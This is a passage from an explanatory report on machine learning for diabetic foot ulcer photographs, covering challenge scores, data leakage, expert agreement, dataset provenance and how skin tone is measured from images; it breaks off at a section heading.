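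Classifying patches is also easier than detecting ulcers in whole photographs. The healthy patches show intact skin, whereas a whole photograph may include the toenails and blood stains that misled detectors in 2020. A detector must also get the size and position of the box around an ulcer right.

In the 2021 challenge, DFUC2021, teams had to sort ulcers into four classes: infected, ischaemic (short of blood), both or neither. The winner's macro F1 score, the equally weighted average of the four classes' F1 scores, was only 0.62 (Yap, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024, *Diabetic foot ulcers segmentation challenge report*). Clinicians judge infection and blood supply partly by touch, so a photograph may not show enough to classify the ulcer.

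Later papers report much higher scores on the same dataset. *Diabetic Foot Ulcers Detection Model Using a Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks–Vision Transformers* reports an accuracy of 98.7% and an F1 score of 97.3%, and lists earlier systems with F1 scores of 43% to 54%. Better networks could explain some of this gap, but the test may also have changed. *An explainable deep learning model for diabetic foot ulcer classification*, for instance, uses its own split of the 5,955 labelled DFUC2021 pictures into training, validation and test sets. Scores from a private split are not comparable with scores from the official test.

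The organisers keep the official test answers private to prevent cheating, so researchers who want to score a system on their own computers have to split the training photographs themselves. *An attention-guided dense convolutional network for automated diabetic foot ulcer segmentation* gives this as its reason for using 1,620 of the public pictures from the 2022 challenge for training and 379 for testing.

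### The same wound in training and test sets

A private split is risky if photographs of the same foot end up in both the training and test sets. The network can then recognise the foot by its scars, its toenails or the blue sheet underneath, so the test partly measures memorisation. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test set reaches the system during training.

The challenge photographs are prone to leakage because clinics photograph the same patients repeatedly. Kendrick, Cassidy and colleagues note in *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Grand Challenge 2022 Summary* (2023) that the 2022 data include the same wound at different stages. One team found 39 pairs of duplicate images among the 2,000 DFUC2020 training photographs.

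If a foot appears in three photographs and software randomly assigns 80% of all photographs to training, any one of the three that lands in the test set has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of the others in the training set. Splitting the photographs by patient prevents this overlap, but some public collections make that impossible. *Proposed dense variational autoencoder model integrated with contrastive learning* split 2,673 foot images individually because the collection has no patient identifiers.

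The effect of leakage on scores is difficult to measure. One DFUC2020 detector had an mAP of 0.9 on a tenth of the training photographs and 0.639 on the official test set, and its developers suspected that it had fitted the training data too closely. *An Enhanced Harmonic Densely Connected Hybrid Transformer Network Architecture* (Cassidy, Mcbride and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for 13 ulcer-outlining networks on 200 random training photographs that the team had held back, and on the official test. All 13 had lower Dice scores, a measure of overlap, on the official test, by 0.06 to 0.14. Leakage is only one possible cause, because the team had also used the 200 photographs to choose the best version of each network, and the official test includes ulcer-free feet.

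The most impressive recent detection result comes from Sarmun, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), who combined YOLOv8 with Faster R-CNN in *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Detection* and reached an mAP of 0.864 at an IoU of 0.5. They describe this as 12.4 points above the challenge leaderboard, which puts the leaderboard's best at 0.74. However, they tested on 200 photographs from the public training set, in which, as they note, the same foot often appears from different angles.

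Sarmun and colleagues' results also show that mAP can rise a lot without a better detector. EfficientDet-D1, a design from the original challenge, had an mAP of 0.569 on the official test and 0.796 on their split, but its F1 score rose only from 0.744 to 0.762. Easier photographs may explain part of the rise in mAP, and keeping uncertain boxes, which raises the highest possible mAP, may explain another part. They report an F1 score of 0.78 for their combined detector, compared with 0.76 for the best combination on the official test in 2020. Their test set had only 242 ulcers, so a difference that small could be chance.

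So 0.74 is a better estimate than 0.864 of detector performance on the official test as of 2024. Much of the newer work is on classification or segmentation, so it doesn't update that figure.

Test photographs can also leak into training without their labels. In 2020, the YOLOv5 team ran its detector on the test photographs, treated the resulting boxes as correct, and trained on them. The 2026 phone system by Ather and colleagues was 95.5% accurate on 3,739 test images. Its developers removed near-duplicates by comparing short digital fingerprints of the images, which is sensible but can miss two views of one wound. However, the first stage of training, which uses no labels, ran on all 24,925 images, including the test set. This is probably a milder problem than leaked labels. A more worrying problem is that the study lists 12,000 images from DFUC2020, which had only about 4,200, so the origin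 of many test images is unclear.

### General-purpose models

Large multimodal models, which accept both images and text, could in principle detect ulcers without special training, but published tests on related tasks are poor substitutes for a test on foot photographs. *From risk classification to clinical action* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five public chatbots on 20 curated cases that required them to judge a patient's risk of an ulcer and plan prevention. The study assessed clinical reasoning rather than ulcer detection, and 20 idealised cases would be too few to measure sensitivity. *Beyond Labels* (2025) is more relevant because it describes an attempt to outline ulcers with a general image-generating model that had not been trained on ulcers.

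Testing a general-purpose model on the public collections would bring back the leakage problem in a form that is harder to check. Developers train these models on huge numbers of web images, and outsiders usually can't find out whether photographs of a particular foot were among them. A fair test would need photographs that have never been online.

### Scoring an outline

The 2022 challenge, DFUC2022, was on segmentation and mainly used the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The two overlapping boxes in the earlier example, which had an IoU of 0.45, have a Dice score of 1,500 / 2,400, or 0.63. Dice is always at least as high as IoU, so a score on one can't be compared directly with a score on the other.

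Pixel accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a system outlines ulcers. *Translating Clinical Delineation of Diabetic Foot Ulcers into Machine Interpretable Segmentation* (2022) shows that 89% of the ulcers in the training set cover less than 5% of the picture. If an ulcer covers 2%, a system that marks nothing labels 98% of pixels correctly, but its Dice score, which measures overlap with the true ulcer area, is 0.

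The winning system, HarDNet-DFUS, had an average Dice score of 0.729 on 2,000 test photographs. The organisers' baseline scored 0.571, and a later entry on the public leaderboard reached 0.745. The top four teams scored between 0.725 and 0.729, and the second-placed team had the highest IoU, so their order means little.

An average Dice score also does not show what kinds of error a system makes. A mask that lies entirely inside the wound and covers 57% of it scores 0.73, but it underestimates the area by 43%. This could badly mislead a clinician tracking whether the wound is shrinking, unless the error were the same at each visit. The average can also include many very poor results. In *Do Diabetic Foot Ulcer Segmentation Models Generalize?*, Benfatah (2026) tested three networks trained on other collections and found that 31% to 43% of 2,000 DFUC2022 photographs had Dice scores below 0.4.

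Including ulcer-free photographs in the test images changed which training method worked best. Under the challenge rules, marking even one pixel on an ulcer-free foot gives that photograph a score of 0. The third-placed team compared several ways of penalising errors during training and found that penalties based on the Dice score worked well on photographs that all contained ulcers, but much worse on the challenge's validation set, which also had ulcer-free feet. A simpler penalty that treats each pixel separately worked best on the validation set. A developer who tests only on photographs of ulcers could therefore choose the wrong system for screening, where most feet have none.

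### How well do experts agree?

All these scores treat the expert's answer as correct. To measure how closely experts agree, Cassidy and Mcbride's team compared outlines by different specialists on 800 random photographs from DFUC2022. The average Dice score between experts was 0.698 and the average IoU was 0.588. Pixel accuracy was much higher, at 98.7%.

The standard deviation of the Dice score was 0.254, so agreement varied widely, and on some photographs the two outlines must have overlapped very little. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as ulcer. A specialist may include the damaged skin around the wound, or draw one outline around two open areas with newly healed skin between them. In several duplicate pairs in DFUC2020, experts had drawn different boxes around the same wound, which also suggests that they disagree about what to include.

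The winning algorithm's average of 0.729 does not show that it outperforms the experts, who averaged 0.698, because the two averages come from different photographs. The experts' figure is from a random fifth of the whole collection, while the algorithm's is from the test half, where the rule for scoring ulcer-free feet can add zeros. The experts' figure also compares two people's outlines, while the algorithm's compares its outlines with a single expert's, which software had smoothed. The smoothing hardly matters, since the outlines before and after it have a Dice score of about 0.96 with each other.

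A system trained on outlines from several experts learns something like their average. Suppose each expert's edge differs from an ideal edge by an independent random error with variance *s*². The distance between two experts' edges then has variance 2*s*², but the distance between the ideal edge and one expert's edge has variance only *s*². A system that had learned the ideal edge would agree with each expert better than the experts agree with each other, and would still score well below 1. The experts' score of 0.698 is therefore not an upper limit for algorithms, and exceeding it doesn't prove better judgement.

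The reference outline can also be worse than the system's. In three cases selected by Cassidy and colleagues, a consultant surgeon and a consultant podiatrist both preferred the network's outline, mainly because the reference outline included surrounding or healed skin. The researchers call these observations preliminary, and three selected cases can't show how often this happens. To find out, several experts would have to outline every test photograph independently. Researchers could then score the system and each expert in the same way against the remaining experts.

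## Whose feet are in the training photographs?

Most public photographs of diabetic foot ulcers come from a hospital trust in Lancashire, in north-west England, and a wound clinic in Milwaukee, in the United States. Their patients therefore influence detectors all over the world. Very few of the Lancashire photographs show dark skin, and little else about the patients is on public record.

### How one English trust came to supply the field

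Researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University published their first attempt to analyse foot ulcers by computer in 2015, and later worked with photographs from Lancashire Teaching Hospitals. *Development of Diabetic Foot Ulcer Datasets* (Yap, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) describes how the university and the hospital trust got approval from a National Health Service ethics committee to share the photographs with other researchers under a licence. Many hospitals photograph wounds, so Lancashire probably stood out because it had permission to share its pictures.

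The team first released small crops in two sets. Part A has 1,038 patches of ulcers and 641 of normal skin, and Part B has 1,459 ulcers that experts labelled for infection and ischaemia. The yearly challenges followed, each with expert labels, a hidden test set and a public leaderboard.

By 2022, researchers in 38 countries had requested the 2020 or 2021 challenge data. The most requests came from China, the United States, India and the United Kingdom. Yap and colleagues report that the organisers approved 72 requests from 47 countries for the 2022 challenge. A foot ulcer detector built in Delhi or Shanghai may therefore be trained mostly on photographs of feet from Lancashire.

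| Set | Source | Images | Expert labels | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFUC2020 | Lancashire | 4,000 photographs | Box around each ulcer | Licence agreement |
| DFUC2021 | Lancashire | 15,683 patches | Infection, ischaemia, both or neither, for 11,689 patches | Licence agreement |
| DFUC2022 | Lancashire | 4,000 photographs | Outline of each ulcer | Licence agreement |
| AZH (2020) | Milwaukee | 1,109 patches | Outline of each ulcer | Public |
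| Foot Ulcer Segmentation Challenge, or FUSeg (2021) | Milwaukee | 1,210 photographs | Outline of each ulcer | Public |

The descriptions of all three Lancashire sets list the same cameras: a Kodak DX4530, a Nikon D3300 and a Nikon Coolpix P100. The sets also share photographs, since DFUC2021 consists of ulcers cropped from DFUC2020 and Part B.

Kendrick and colleagues state that all 4,000 photographs in DFUC2022 came from the Lancashire foot clinics. *Translating Clinical Delineation of Diabetic Foot Ulcers into Machine Interpretable Segmentation* credits medical experts from five health organisations, including one in New Zealand and one in Jersey, with helping to build the dataset, so the photographs can seem more international than they are.

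The word "heterogeneous" can mislead in the same way. *Quantifying the Effect of Image Similarity on Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification* (2023) calls DFUC2021 heterogeneous because the cameras and settings varied. This variety helps a network handle bad lighting and odd angles, but it doesn't widen the range of patients.

### Two sets from one Milwaukee clinic

*Fully automatic wound segmentation with deep convolutional neural networks* (Wang, Anisuzzaman and colleagues, 2020) describes the AZH set, named after the Advancing the Zenith of Healthcare Wound and Vascular Center. The set contains 1,109 images from 889 patients, taken with a Canon compact camera and an iPad Pro in whatever light was available.

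The team released cropped images of the wounds rather than whole photographs. A detection network found the wounds, and software cropped each photograph to the wound and filled the rest of a small square with black. AZH is therefore of little use for training a system to search a whole foot. Many of the crops are tiny, and the wound region in the training set averages 71 by 104 pixels, according to Cassidy and colleagues (2024). The cropping may also have left out wounds that the network failed to find, which would make the set easier than the clinic's caseload.

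The later FUSeg set shows more of the foot. Its organisers published the first photographs in March 2021, according to the Foot Ulcer Segmentation Challenge website (2021). *Translating Clinical Delineation* criticises the set for heavy image compression and for outlines that appear to be partly machine-made. The paper introduces a rival set, but others can easily check the compression damage.

*Early Explorations of Lightweight Models for Wound Segmentation on Mobile Devices* (2024) reports that the FUSeg images were collected from 889 patients between October 2019 and April 2021. Wang and colleagues had published the same patient count for AZH in December 2020, four months before the FUSeg collection ended. Either no new patients were added or one paper's count was copied from the other.

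Benfatah compared seven public wound collections using digital fingerprints of the images and found that AZH and FUSeg share a large fraction of identical pictures. A developer who trained a model on one and tested it on the other would be testing it partly on its own training photographs.

### Medetec, Alzubaidi and repackaged copies

Medetec is an undated public collection of images of many kinds of wound. According to the 2022 overview by Yap and colleagues, researchers often use a version with 160 images, only 46 of which show diabetic foot ulcers. Benfatah used those 160 images as an outside test set for networks and described every image as a diabetic foot ulcer. If the overview is right, about 70% of the images show other wounds, so the test is weak evidence about diabetic foot ulcers.

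Another public collection, released in 2020 and known by the name of its lead author, Alzubaidi, has 493 images for classification.

Copies of these sets also circulate under other names. One folder in Benfatah's audit appeared to be a separate collection but consisted almost entirely of DFUC2022 photographs. *Early Explorations* pooled 3,010 labelled images from DFUC2022 and FUSeg, discarded 123 duplicates, and split the rest at random rather than by patient.

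### How many photographs show darker skin?

In 2024, Cassidy and colleagues searched the public wound collections for photographs of darker skin, meaning types IV to VI on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which run from moderate brown to deeply pigmented. They needed these photographs to test a system trained on light skin, in an experiment described later.

| Collection | Images | Types IV to VI | Share |
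|---|---|---|---|
| DFUC2022 | 4,000 | 68 | 1.7% |
| AZH | 1,109 | 81 | 7.3% |
| FUSeg, images with available outlines | 1,010 | 190 | 18.8% |

The shares are approximate, since the team's light and dark groups together contain 25 to 39 fewer images per collection than the published totals, perhaps because of duplicates. Using the smaller totals would change the shares by at most half a percentage point.

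The team meant to search these three collections completely. Its figures for collections without outlines may be too low, because it needed only 342 images without outlines to match the number with them. It took 52 from Alzubaidi's 493 images, 8 from Medetec's full collection of 608, and 115 from a set of 2,686 wound images called Wseg.

If the 68 dark-skinned images in DFUC2022 are spread evenly across the dataset, about 34 of its 2,000 training photographs show darker skin. Those 34 cover three skin types, so there may be hardly any of the darkest type.

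The Milwaukee sets look much better, but their counts can't just be added. AZH and FUSeg share images, so some of the 81 are probably among the 190. The full total of 342, including three images from a smaller collection, could contain as few as 261 different pictures.

The two Milwaukee sets also supply 271 of the 342, or 79%. In a pooled test, most of the dark-skinned feet would therefore come from one American clinic and most of the light-skinned ones from one English trust. The photographs also differ in camera, lighting, compression and cropping. Any of these differences could cause a gap in accuracy between the two groups, and they could also hide a real effect of skin tone. To separate the causes, researchers would need photographs of light and dark skin taken in the same clinic with the same equipment.

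The count depends on people judging Fitzpatrick type from photographs, although the scale describes how skin reacts to the sun. An automated estimate of skin tone conflicts with this hand count, and the next section compares the two.

### More images do not always mean more patients

The number of images in a dataset can be a misleading guide to the number of people in it. Part B has 210 ulcers with ischaemia, either alone or with infection. Flipping, rotating and cropping the images of these ulcers produced 4,935 patches, or about 23 per ulcer, but added no new feet.

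DFUC2021 is similar on a smaller scale. The DFUC2020 photographs contain 4,593 labelled ulcers, and Part B has 1,459, so the 15,683 patches come from about 6,000 ulcers at most. In *Analysis Towards Classification of Infection and Ischaemia of Diabetic Foot Ulcers*, Yap, Cassidy and colleagues (2021) report removing exact copies and keeping each case in either the training set or the test set. This prevents the worst leakage, but the dataset still has far fewer independent examples than patches.

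*Guided Conditional Diffusion Classifier (ConDiff) for Enhanced Prediction of Infection* (2024) kept 1,667 of the 5,892 infection patches in Part B after taking steps to prevent leakage, including a split by patient.

Repeated pictures of the same patient also make test results less certain. If each patient supplies *m* photographs, and *ρ* measures how similar the results are for one patient's photographs, *n* photographs carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

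Suppose a detector finds the ulcer in 51 of 68 photographs of dark-skinned feet, which is 75%. If the photographs show 68 different people, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If they show 17 people photographed four times each, and *ρ* is 0.8, the 68 photographs give as much information as 68 / 3.4 = 20 independent ones, and the margin is about 19 points. The true sensitivity could then be from 56% to 94%, which is too wide a range to show whether the detector is worse on dark skin.

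Milwaukee's figures work out to only about 1.2 to 1.4 photographs per patient. Outsiders can't calculate this for the Lancashire sets because their published descriptions don't give the number of patients, so the 68 images of dark skin in DFUC2022 could come from 60 people or from ten.

### What the documentation leaves out

The organisers of DFUC2022 filled in a standard form that asks what is known about the patients, such as their sex and medical history. The answer in *Diabetic Foot Ulcers Grand Challenge 2022* is only "People with diabetic foot ulcers." Cassidy and colleagues note that some other wound collections include darker skin, but none records how many images show it. Their inventory of 12 collections covers image size, task and access, but not country, patient details or skin tone.

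The missing details limit what anyone can learn from a test:

- **Skin tone and ethnicity.** In their 2020 description of DFUC2020, Cassidy and colleagues write that the patients are of various ethnicities but mostly white, and give no numbers. Without a label on each image, researchers can't report sensitivity by group.
- **Ulcer stage.** The same description mentions ulcers at different stages of healing, again without numbers. A system might find nearly all large, established wounds and few new ones, and its average score wouldn't reveal this. New wounds matter most at home.
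- **Dates.** The Lancashire photographs come from "the past few years", so it is hard to tell how old the cameras and clinical routines are.

According to the challenge form, the intended users include people at risk of an ulcer, but the patients photographed already had one. Somebody has usually noticed a wound by the time a medical photographer takes a picture of it in a specialist clinic, so the ulcers that patients miss are probably the rarest in the data.

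Some of the documentation is contradictory. According to the DFUC2022 form, two experts outlined the ulcers and agreed closely, with an IoU above 0.9. Later papers mention five experts, and agreement in the 2024 study was much lower, at 0.588. The form's instructions also include the damaged skin around the ulcer in the outline, whereas the 2024 study mentions only the ulcer. Including that skin can make the outline much larger, so a developer needs to know which instruction applied.

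The infection labels have a similar problem. Yap and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they checked the DFUC2021 labels against medical records. But some of the DFUC2021 patches come from Part B, and according to the ConDiff paper, two consultants labelled Part B from the photographs alone. A network trained on such labels can learn to predict a doctor's impression of a photograph, which may differ from whether the foot is infected.

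### Newer collections, and who can use them

Sequeira and Neves's *A Dataset for Diabetic Foot Assessment* describes a Portuguese collection, open to academics on request, in which no patient appears twice. At a public health unit in Loures-Odivelas, near Lisbon, four cameras photograph the foot from above, below and both sides. A health professional takes the photographs with one button during a routine check, then labels the foot as low, medium or high risk. The professional also tests pulses and sensation, so the label reflects much more than the photographs.

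The collection had 503 images when Sequeira and Neves described it, and 446 of its labels were "low risk". They report eight images per person, which would mean only about 63 people, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the labels count images or people. The labels concern the risk of a future ulcer, so the set is better suited to prediction than to detection. But unlike most of the Lancashire photographs, its images show feet as they appear in a hurried clinic, often badly positioned.

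In Saudi Arabia, King Saud University Medical City has 115 ulcer photographs taken with a Fujifilm camera. Cassidy and colleagues classed all 115 as skin types IV to VI, which makes the set larger than the dark-skinned part of DFUC2022. The set is private, so outsiders can't use it to check a detector.

Other private collections are much larger. The 2024 study mentions a Swiss set of 1,096 foot ulcer images and a commercial wound app trained on 467,000 photographs from North American hospitals. The app's photographs may well include many dark-skinned patients, but its developers did not disclose the collection's exact make-up.

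*Protocol for metadata and image collection at diabetic foot ulcer clinics* describes a Canadian plan to record information about each case along with the photograph, which would fix many of the gaps described above. A Peruvian collection of foot selfies, covered in a later section, is more relevant to home use.

The 2024 challenge, described in Diabetic Foot Ulcer Grand Challenge (2024), offered 2,000 real training photographs and 2,000 generated ones. A generator trained on photographs of feet from Lancashire will mostly produce images of similar feet, so adding synthetic images is no substitute for photographing new patients.

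### Where people with diabetes live

Sequeira and Neves cite an estimate that 11.1% of adults worldwide have diabetes and a projection that more than 850 million people will have it by 2050. Most adults with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, and China and India have the largest numbers. But all the images in DFUC2022, AZH and FUSeg come from Lancashire and Milwaukee. Lancashire's share is between 63% and 77%, depending on how much the two Milwaukee sets overlap.

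A detector trained on unrepresentative photographs may still work elsewhere if it relies on texture and shape that differ little between populations. But the test photographs come from the same collections, so a good score on them doesn't show whether the detector works for most of the world's patients. None of the challenge photographs were taken in India, for example, although an Indian college helped to organise the challenges and Indian researchers are among the most frequent users of the data. A hospital in Chennai would have to photograph and label its own patients' feet to find out whether a detector works on them.

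## How is skin tone measured from a photograph?

Cassidy and colleagues counted by hand and found darker skin in 1.7% of the DFUC2022 photographs. In 2025 another team used software to classify photographs from the same English hospital trust, and 66% came out as brown or dark. Anyone reporting a detector's accuracy by skin tone has to choose among methods that can disagree this much.

### Fitzpatrick types

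The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease. A person's type depends on how their skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* that the first version had no types for dark skin. The current version still divides light skin more finely than dark skin. A person's type stays the same for life, but their skin tone changes with the season.

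Doctors assign a Fitzpatrick skin type by asking how easily the patient burns and tans. People who label photographs can't ask, so they guess from the colour. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 64 patients at a New York cancer centre, with roughly equal numbers of each type. Dermatologists assigned the types from the patients' answers, and 1,327 users of a labelling app, about a third of them medical students, judged close-up photographs of the same patients' skin.

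The crowd's label matched the dermatologist's for 55.8% of the images. Agreement was highest at the ends of the scale (79.6% for type VI and 74.2% for type I) and lowest for type IV (36.1%). The low agreement on type IV is a problem for accuracy studies because many, like the hand count, draw the line between lighter and darker skin at that type.

Even a correct Fitzpatrick type is only a rough guide to skin colour. Weir and colleagues measured the patients' skin with a colorimeter, a handheld device that reads colour under its own controlled light, and found that the colours of different types overlapped heavily, especially from IV to VI. The types don't correspond to race either, since the ten patients with type IV included white, Black, Asian and American Indian people.

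### The Monk scale

The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a ten-shade chart with Google to better represent the range of human skin tones and make images easier to label. The rater picks the closest shade. When two raters assessed the New York patients in person, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much less when using a commercial guide of 138 swatches, probably because neighbouring swatches look alike.

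Agreement was lower with photographs. One of the raters judged the same patients again from whole-body photographs at least four weeks later, and agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.66 under polarised light and 0.61 under white light. The rater chose shades 0.7 of a step lighter on average when using the white-light photographs. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) also reports that the same person can rate the same picture differently on different occasions.

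The Monk shades matched the colorimeter's readings somewhat better than Fitzpatrick types did, but they also overlapped. There is no detailed public account of how Monk chose and spaced them.

### The individual typology angle

The individual typology angle (ITA) is a number that software can calculate from the colour of skin. The software first converts red, green and blue values to CIELAB, a colour system from 1976 that approximates human vision. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* explains its three values:

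- **L\*** is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white).
- **a\*** runs from green to red, and rises with erythema.
- **b\*** runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

The angle uses only L\* and b\*:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

The last part converts radians to degrees. On a graph with b\* across and L\* up, ITA is the angle between the horizontal and the line from the point (0, 50) to the skin's colour. The angle is large and positive for pale skin, which lies well above that point, and negative for dark skin, which lies below it.

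*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of devices that read blood oxygen through the skin, uses the standard six classes:

| Class | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | 55° or more |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

Some papers omit the minus sign in the last cut-off, so tables are worth checking before copying. The classes have a history much like Fitzpatrick's. According to Weir and colleagues, they began as four, from very light to tan, based on about 35,000 measurements of people of European ancestry, and researchers added the darker ones later. The intermediate class spans 13°, while the dark class spans 60°.

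### How exposure changes the class

Suppose the skin beside an ulcer has L\* = 65 and b\* = 15. Then (65 − 50) / 15 = 1, and the ITA is 45°, which is classed as light. In a darker exposure of the same foot, L\* might be 45. If b\* is still 15, (45 − 50) / 15 = −0.33 and the ITA is about −18°, which is classed as brown, three classes darker.

In a real photograph, dimmer light would also reduce b\*, to about 11 in this case. The ITA would then be about −24°, which is still classified as brown. By the CIELAB formulas, this skin would be classified as brown after losing about 40% of its light, and as dark after losing about 60%.

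The colour of the lamp also affects the ITA. If a yellowish lamp raised b\* from 15 to 30 and left L\* at 65, the ITA would fall to 27°, and the same skin would be classified as tan.

Bluish pixels cause a different error. If L\* is 65 and b\* is −15, the ratio is −1 and the formula gives −45°, so a fairly bright pixel counts as dark skin. A related function, arctan2, accounts for the signs of both the numerator and denominator and gives 135°, which counts as very light. Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification*, found that the choice between these two functions alone changed the skin-tone class of about 21.6% of the 10,015 images in a widely used skin-lesion dataset.

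### How well software measures tone from pixels

Kalb and colleagues compared four published ways of calculating ITA on that set, which comes from Austria and Australia. The methods gave clearly different distributions of skin tone. Two of them agreed that the skin was tan or darker in only eight images, and a dermatologist who looked at those eight thought they probably showed type III or lighter. The researchers concluded that the pictures labelled as dark skin were "actually dark images of skin".

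Weir and colleagues calculated ITA from close-up photographs and compared it with a colorimeter's direct measurement at the same spot. Agreement was between 0.00 and 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the team had set the cameras' colour balance with a white card at the start of the study.

Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025), in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, tested ways of measuring skin colour on 10,000 computer-generated pictures of skin under 18 kinds of lighting. They needed no measuring device because they knew how much melanin, the main skin pigment, each picture represented. One method sampled small patches near the edges of each picture and kept the lightest. Melanin alone explained 39% of the variation in this method's ITA values, and melanin and lighting together explained 70%. Methods that first separated healthy skin from the lesion, or looked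 for the main skin colour, were less sensitive to lighting, but lighting still accounted for more than 20% of the variation in their values.

Neural networks can also be trained to assign a skin type directly. Benčević and colleagues trained one that reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across skin types) of 72%, compared with 27% to 29% for the ITA methods. But they trained and tested it on the same kind of artificial image, so its accuracy on real skin is unknown.

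A classifier intended for foot ulcer imaging has a similar problem. *Skin Tone Benchmark Dataset for Diabetic Foot Ulcers and Machine Learning* (Sobhan, Al Mamun and Godavarty, 2022) reports an accuracy of up to 99.98%, but the 9,000 samples are small squares from photographs of a printed Fitzpatrick sticker, which lacks the hair, callus, veins and curves of real skin.

### Two estimates for one hospital trust

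The 2025 estimate comes from *Evaluating Skin Tone Fairness in Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Reis, Pinto-Coelho and colleagues. They pooled 2,224 patches from two Lancashire collections, Part B and DFUC2021. They assumed that wounds are roughly round and seldom reach the corners of a patch, so they sampled a square in each corner and took the median ITA of all the sampled pixels. They did this with squares 3%, 6% and 10% as wide as the patch and kept the most common class.

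The software classified 116 patches as very light, 116 as light, 173 as intermediate, 354 as tan, 901 as brown and 564 as dark. Brown and dark together make up 66%. (The paper's text gives dark the larger share, but by its counts brown is larger.) The software classified 82% of patches as tan or darker, the nearest ITA equivalent of Fitzpatrick types IV to VI, compared with 1.7% for those types in the hand count.

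The hand count used whole photographs from DFUC2022, so the two teams didn't assess the same images. Some feet appear several times in the patches, and the counts in *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Grand Challenge 2021* (2021) work out to about three patches per ulcer. But repetition can't explain the gap, because each brown or dark ulcer would have to appear about 110 times as often as each lighter one to turn a true share of 1.7% into 66%. The Lancashire patients are also reportedly mostly white.

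People counting by hand may well have missed some type IV feet. If they recognised only 36% of the darker-skinned feet, as the crowd did for type IV in New York, the true share of such feet in DFUC2022 would be about 4.7%. That is nearly three times the published figure but far below 66%.

Because a foot is curved, the clinic's room lighting leaves parts of it in shadow. Skin that faces about 53° away from a single lamp gets only 60% of the light it would get face-on, which is enough of a loss to turn the light skin in the example brown. Patches in the corners are the most likely to include the side of the foot or the gap between two toes.

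When an ulcer is on a toe or the edge of the heel, some corners of the image show background instead of the foot. A nearly black background with L\* = 15 and b\* = 2 has an ITA of about −87°, so it counts as very dark skin. Pale blue cloth would also count as dark skin if the software used plain arctan, as in the formula Reis and colleagues print.

**Inflamed or stained skin.** Redness around a wound usually makes the skin less bright, and ITA ignores a\*, the value that would show that the change is redness. Dried blood and the brown stains that old inflammation can leave also lower L\*. Goyal, Reeves and colleagues (2019) state in *Recognition of Ischaemia and Infection in Diabetic Foot Ulcers* that the photographs in Part B were taken after debridement, so fresh blood is likely.

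The Lancashire team cropped many of the ulcers at several magnifications. The corners of a tight crop lie close to the wound and its inflamed border, while those of a wide crop are more likely to be in shadow or off the foot. A long or irregular wound can also extend into a corner.

The method used by Reis and colleagues has little protection against these problems. Each small square lies inside the larger ones, so the vote among the three sizes mostly repeats the same measurement. The median gives a wrong answer once about half of the sampled pixels are unsuitable, which happens when two of the four corners are bad.

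The hand count is therefore much closer to the truth. Shadow and background probably explain most of the software's excess, since they can affect any patch, but the share due to each cause is a guess. Raters could check this quickly by looking at the corner squares of 200 random patches next to the original photographs and counting how many contain well-lit, healthy skin.

### Measuring tone on the patient

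The sole is usually paler than the rest of the body, and the difference is greatest in people with dark skin. Many foot ulcers are on the sole, so a close-up can make a dark-skinned patient look lighter than they are. This error can't explain the 66% figure, because it works in the opposite direction, but it may have lowered the hand count.

The sole is also hard to rate. Of the 11 body sites in the New York study, it had the lowest agreement between ratings from photographs and ratings in person, at 0.38 under polarised light and 0.42 under white light. The calf reached 0.74 under polarised light. Callus and shadow are likely reasons. Older people with dark skin also often have dark patches on their soles, as Dhoonmoon warns clinicians in *The relevance of skin tones in the diabetic foot*.

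Dhoonmoon recommends matching the patient's upper inner arm to a printed chart, because tone varies across the body. A clinic could do this when it takes the photograph and store the result with the image. A device is more repeatable than a chart. In a New York study, three colorimeter readings of the same spot on the skin agreed almost perfectly (0.98), and each took a few seconds. In the pulse oximeter study, researchers took four readings from the back of each patient's hand and used the median L\* and b\*.

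A repeatable reading can still be wrong. In *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices. Each device's repeated readings agreed closely, but one device gave an ITA about 36° lower on average than the other. In the most extreme case, the lower-reading device classified a person who reported having type I skin as dark.

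Such differences could determine whether a study meets a diversity target. Draft US guidance for pulse oximeter trials requires at least 12.5% of participants to have an ITA below −50°. Of the 52 people, 2 (4%) were below that threshold when measured with one device and 9 (17%) when measured with the other.

The two devices ranked people in mostly the same order (correlation 0.91), so a single device is a reasonable way to compare patients within one study. However, its readings may not fit cut-offs set with another device. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues suggest using several methods in parallel. Cost is another obstacle, since the devices sell for about $1,500 and $8,500.

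For foot photographs, a sensible minimum would be two chart readings, one from the inner arm to record the patient's skin tone and one from healthy skin near the ulcer to record the skin that the detector has to tell apart from the wound. For old collections whose patients can't be measured, the best option is to have several people rate the whole photograph and to publish how often they agree.

### What a wrong label does to a fairness result

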